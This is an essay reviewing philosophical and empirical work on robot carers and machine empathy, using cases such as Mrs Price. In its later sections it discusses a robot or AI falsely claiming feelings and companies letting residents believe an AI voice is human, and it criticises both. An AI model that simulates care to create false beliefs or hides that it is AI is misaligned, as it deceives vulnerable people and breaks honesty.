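*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), by a philosopher and an aged-care consultant in Australia, makes the best-known case against robot carers. It distinguishes physical services, such as lifting, from emotional labour, such as conversation and sympathy. In practice the same person usually provides both. For many frail people, the worker who showers them or cleans their room is their only regular human contact. The paper cites official figures showing that older Australians who lived alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves.

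If a robot takes over showering, residents may also lose the conversation they had with the carer who washed them. Developers say that staff will have more time to talk, but Sparrow and Sparrow expect managers to cut staff instead, since wages made up 75% to 80% of the operating costs of Australian homes for people with high needs. They think a home would plainly be a dystopia if robots washed, fed, monitored and entertained everyone, and residents saw only each other, relatives and community workers.

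Prescott, in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, replies that this is a slippery-slope argument and that its proponents haven't shown how likely the slide is. He recommends also looking for what might prevent it. That is fair. A regulator could, for example, require a minimum number of hours of human company. But care homes face financial pressure, and a home that buys a robot to save money will probably expect it to do so.

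This argument would apply even to a robot with feelings, if the robot left people with less human company. Sparrow and Sparrow also make an argument directly about empathy, which is that some responses make sense only between creatures that share the same frailties. If a human carer cries when Mrs Price talks about Arthur, the tears mean something because the carer can also lose people and will also die. A robot could produce drops of water at the right moment, but they wouldn't have that meaning.

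They also doubt that a robot can give people the respect that makes their choices feel like choices. When a human cleaner moves a chair because Mrs Price wants it by the window, another person has treated her wishes as important. A robot would move the chair without giving her this recognition. If the same is true of permission, a robot could obey every refusal and still not respect the person who refused. The argument has some merit, but it proves less than it seems to, because people can exercise autonomy without this recognition, as someone does when she steers her own wheelchair.

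Montemayor and colleagues base their argument on medicine, citing studies in which patients told doctors more when they sensed that the doctor was emotionally in tune with them. Patients also followed treatment better when they trusted the doctor, and that trust depended heavily on whether the doctor seemed genuinely worried when there was cause for worry. Patients who had just learned they had cancer coped better if they felt the doctor was emotionally present. These benefits came from how the patient experienced the doctor at that moment, not from how well the doctor could predict people's behaviour.

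The paper then considers an imitation it calls "empathy*", which produces the right behaviour without sharing any feeling. It rejects this on the grounds that a machine has no intention to help that could direct its attention, so it would attend to the right thing only by accident, and vulnerable people shouldn't have to rely on that.

"Accident" seems the wrong word for a machine that engineers designed and tested to notice certain things. A smoke alarm doesn't intend to help, but it isn't an accident when it goes off in a fire. The argument is stronger for situations that nobody designed or tested for, such as Mrs Price's.

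Montemayor and colleagues also weaken their claim that machine empathy is impossible. To avoid resting their case on consciousness, they concede that empathy requires no particular inner experience, only attention that follows the other person's emotional shifts. Engineers could try to build that kind of attention. If the benefits depend on patients feeling that someone is worried about them, a convincing machine might produce those benefits too. The objection would then be that the machine misleads patients, which is an ethical objection rather than an obstacle in principle.

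### What anyone can demand of a carer

At the end of a 12-hour shift, a care assistant may feel nothing for the ninth person she undresses. If she knocks, covers him, warns him about the cold flannel and stops when he stiffens, she has still given acceptable care. An employer can train her to do these things and an inspector can check them, but neither can require her to feel concern. It would be odd to require concern from a robot when nobody enforces that standard for her.

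Many human professionals don't show much empathy. *In praise of empathic AI* describes a study in which health professionals compared answers to medical questions from an internet forum, and rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of verified doctors. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames doctors' lack of empathy on paperwork, short appointments and burnout in the health system, and recommends giving doctors more time. Giving care home staff more time would also be better than using a polite machine, though it would cost much more.

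But we accept the tired assistant's numbness partly because we assume it will pass. If she had never cared about anyone, we would worry about what she did when no inspector was there. Concern makes considerate behaviour more reliable, because someone who minds whether Mr Dale is frightened doesn't need a rule for each way of frightening him. A robot's reliability has to come from other sources, such as fixed limits, tests and people who read its records. It may behave more consistently than she does during routine care but handle unusual situations less well.

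Some people would prefer a carer without feelings. The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) mentions observations that some people would prefer a robot to a human for help with intimate care, which fits the evidence on embarrassment. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, two participants thought they might tell a machine things they would keep from a doctor who could judge them. Sympathy can also be tiring to receive, and Mrs Price may not want to look after a tearful carer on Arthur's birthday.

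If care is complete only when the person takes it up as care, as Kittay holds, then what people want from a carer should count heavily. Sparrow and Sparrow agree that older people should decide, and they acknowledge some evidence that people prefer robots in certain roles. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would study the evidence and question both roboticists and their critics before voting. People should be able to choose more expensive human care, or human care for fewer hours, as well as a robot or no carer. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that such a poll would reject most of the proposed uses of robots, but it would have to be held to find out whether they are right.

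### How people rate sympathy from a machine

Experiments show that people value sympathy less when they think a machine wrote it, though the size of the effect varies between experiments. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by an AI model, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. Those who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, rather than from those that only showed understanding.

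Some participants suspected, unprompted, that a reply presented as human had been written with AI's help, and they also found it less empathic. So if a care company uses software to write the warm messages its staff send to families, families may start to discount the messages that staff write themselves.

Festor and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In their first experiment, 641 people read advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers told one group that all the texts came from humans, told another that all came from AI, and told a third nothing about the source. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the first two groups.

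| What readers rated | Human text, "human" label | Human text, "AI" label | AI text, "human" label | AI text, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Detects the other person's feelings | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Seems to have felt something similar | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Seems moved to engage with the person | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

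Every rating was lower under the AI label, but by at most 0.22 points, and none of the label effects passed the researchers' threshold for significance. The true author mattered more than the label. Readers preferred GPT-4's texts on everything except shared feeling, where there was no significant difference. A second experiment with 500 people had broadly similar results.

The two sets of results may differ because of who was in trouble. Rubin's participants had written about their own lives, whereas Festor's were judging advice to somebody else. People probably care more about who is sympathising when they are upset themselves. Festor and colleagues had also picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, so their results may not apply to typical machine prose.

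People's choices are consistent with Rubin's results. The preprint *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* describes four studies in which Joshua Wenger and colleagues let 691 people choose whether to receive an empathic reply from a human or from AI. *The AI Empathy Paradox* reports that they chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI's replies more highly.

All of these experiments used text. They did not involve undressing or touch, and participants could close the window if they disliked a reply. The earlier experiments on touch suggest that people often welcome a robot's comforting hand less than its practical one, so high ratings for written sympathy are not a good reason to have a robot stroke Mrs Price's arm. The texts were also one-off replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds that machine sympathy tends to follow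 a pattern, which someone who liked it at first may find grating after forty mornings.

### "I know this is hard"

Suppose the robot notices that Mrs Price is crying and says "I know this is hard". This may be true if it means only that the robot's software has classified her as distressed. But most people would take it to mean that the speaker has some idea what grief is like and is sorry that she is going through it. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls such statements untruthful when they come from AI, however well phrased, because AI has no experience to share.

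Sparrow and Sparrow explain why this could harm someone who finds it comforting. Most of us want people to care about us, not merely to believe that they do. Few people would move permanently into a machine that simulated a happier life, even if they would never find out it was a simulation. So if Mrs Price feels better only because she thinks the robot cares, she hasn't got what she wanted. Someone who sets out to create that belief is manipulating her, even with kind intentions.

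Montemayor and colleagues go further and call simulated empathy the opposite of empathy, because it makes people respond socially when there is nobody there. Townsend and colleagues more cautiously note that norms of transparency may make it impermissible to build machines that mimic care.

The charge of deception is weaker if the person knows what she is talking to. A recorded voice that apologises for a late train deceives nobody, and people cry at films without believing the characters are real. Mrs Price could enjoy a kind phrase from the robot in the same way. Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that this would do lasting good and compare it to having an interesting view from the window. They also think people can respond to a machine as if it cared without consciously believing that it does. If so, telling Mrs Price once that the robot has no feelings won't be enough to answer the charge.

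Disclosure works even less well for Mr Dale, who may mistake the robot for a person no matter how often it corrects him. Montemayor and colleagues accept that people with mild or moderate dementia might benefit from believing that a machine has empathy, but see a conflict between doing them good and respecting them. One of the three researchers has argued elsewhere for alternatives to deceptive robot pets, such as supervised visits from real animals.

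Companies also have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. Harvard D3, in an article for businesses on the research by Rubin and colleagues, warns that disclosure may threaten engagement and quality scores. A care company that measured residents' satisfaction could improve its score by letting them think the robot's voice belonged to a human. This is a good reason to require disclosure regardless of its effect on scores.

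The simplest alternative is for the robot to speak plainly. It can be polite and useful without claiming feelings or making promises it can't keep.

| Instead of | The robot could say |
|---|---|
| "I know this is hard." | "You're crying. Shall I stop, or carry on?" |
| "I'm so sorry about Arthur." | "You told me it's Arthur's birthday. Would you like to ring your sister?" |
| "Everything will be all right." | "I've only your feet left to wash. It'll take about two minutes." |
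| "I'm here for you." | "I'll stay in the room until your sister answers." |

These sentences leave out only what would be false, and the robot must still work out what Mrs Price may be feeling and what might help. Some people will find them cold. Montemayor and colleagues would allow competent adults to use software that openly reflects their emotions back to them, like a smart diary, as long as nobody calls it empathy.

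### Calling a human

Suggesting a call to her sister also starts to hand Mrs Price over to someone who can grieve with her. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione, 2024) proposes that robots in nursing homes watch for distress caused by the robot or by the absence of humans, and pass control to a human when someone needs compassion.

The handover can easily go wrong. If Mrs Price is wet and half naked, the robot should first cover her and make sure she is warm. It should ask before calling anyone, because she may want to cry in private. An operator reading from a script in a distant support centre might comfort her less than silence would. Her sister, a neighbour or the carer who comes on Thursdays would be better, so somebody should ask her in advance whom to call.

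The right person may not be free straight away, but that may not matter much. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from AI. Mrs Price might prefer an afternoon visit to a sympathetic machine at nine in the morning. But she can't wait until the afternoon to be dried, so the robot would finish the practical work if she still agreed.

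### Which tasks can a machine take on?

The disagreement about empathy matters most when people decide which work to give to a machine. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that whether an AI needs empathy depends on its use. It says that people in therapy or long-term treatment for a chronic illness need to feel truly cared for, whereas a care assistant may only need to help. *Why care resists coding* accepts AI that supports a professional who remains answerable for the care, and objects mainly to AI that replaces part of the relationship with the patient.

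| Position | What a machine may do | What humans should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Townsend and colleagues | Dress people and do similar work under rules that people have written | Imagining how the rules affect people, and answering when the robot needs help |
| Sparrow and Sparrow | Help staff to lift and turn people or carry trays, if nobody loses human company | Conversation, comfort, and most washing, feeding and cleaning |
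| Montemayor and colleagues | Help with diagnosis and data, or give openly artificial feedback on emotions | Being with people who are ill, grieving or afraid |
| Considerate behaviour is enough | Any task in which it reliably respects permission, privacy and comfort | Whatever the person wants a human to do |

The last position seems right for helping Mrs Hall with her blouse. She needs a carer that asks, covers her and stops when she winces, and if she is happy for a machine to do it, she loses little because it has no feelings. She should still see enough people during the week, and the care plan should count her time with them separately from the hours of physical help. Otherwise a care company could replace her only visitor with a machine and report that she was getting more care than before.

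The work is harder to divide by task in Mrs Price's case. On most mornings her wash is practical, and a considerate robot might do it well. On Arthur's birthday, she may need the same wash to be done by someone who knew him. The home can't predict every such morning, so it needs to keep a human within reach every day. That person won't be needed on most days, so the post will be an obvious one to cut.
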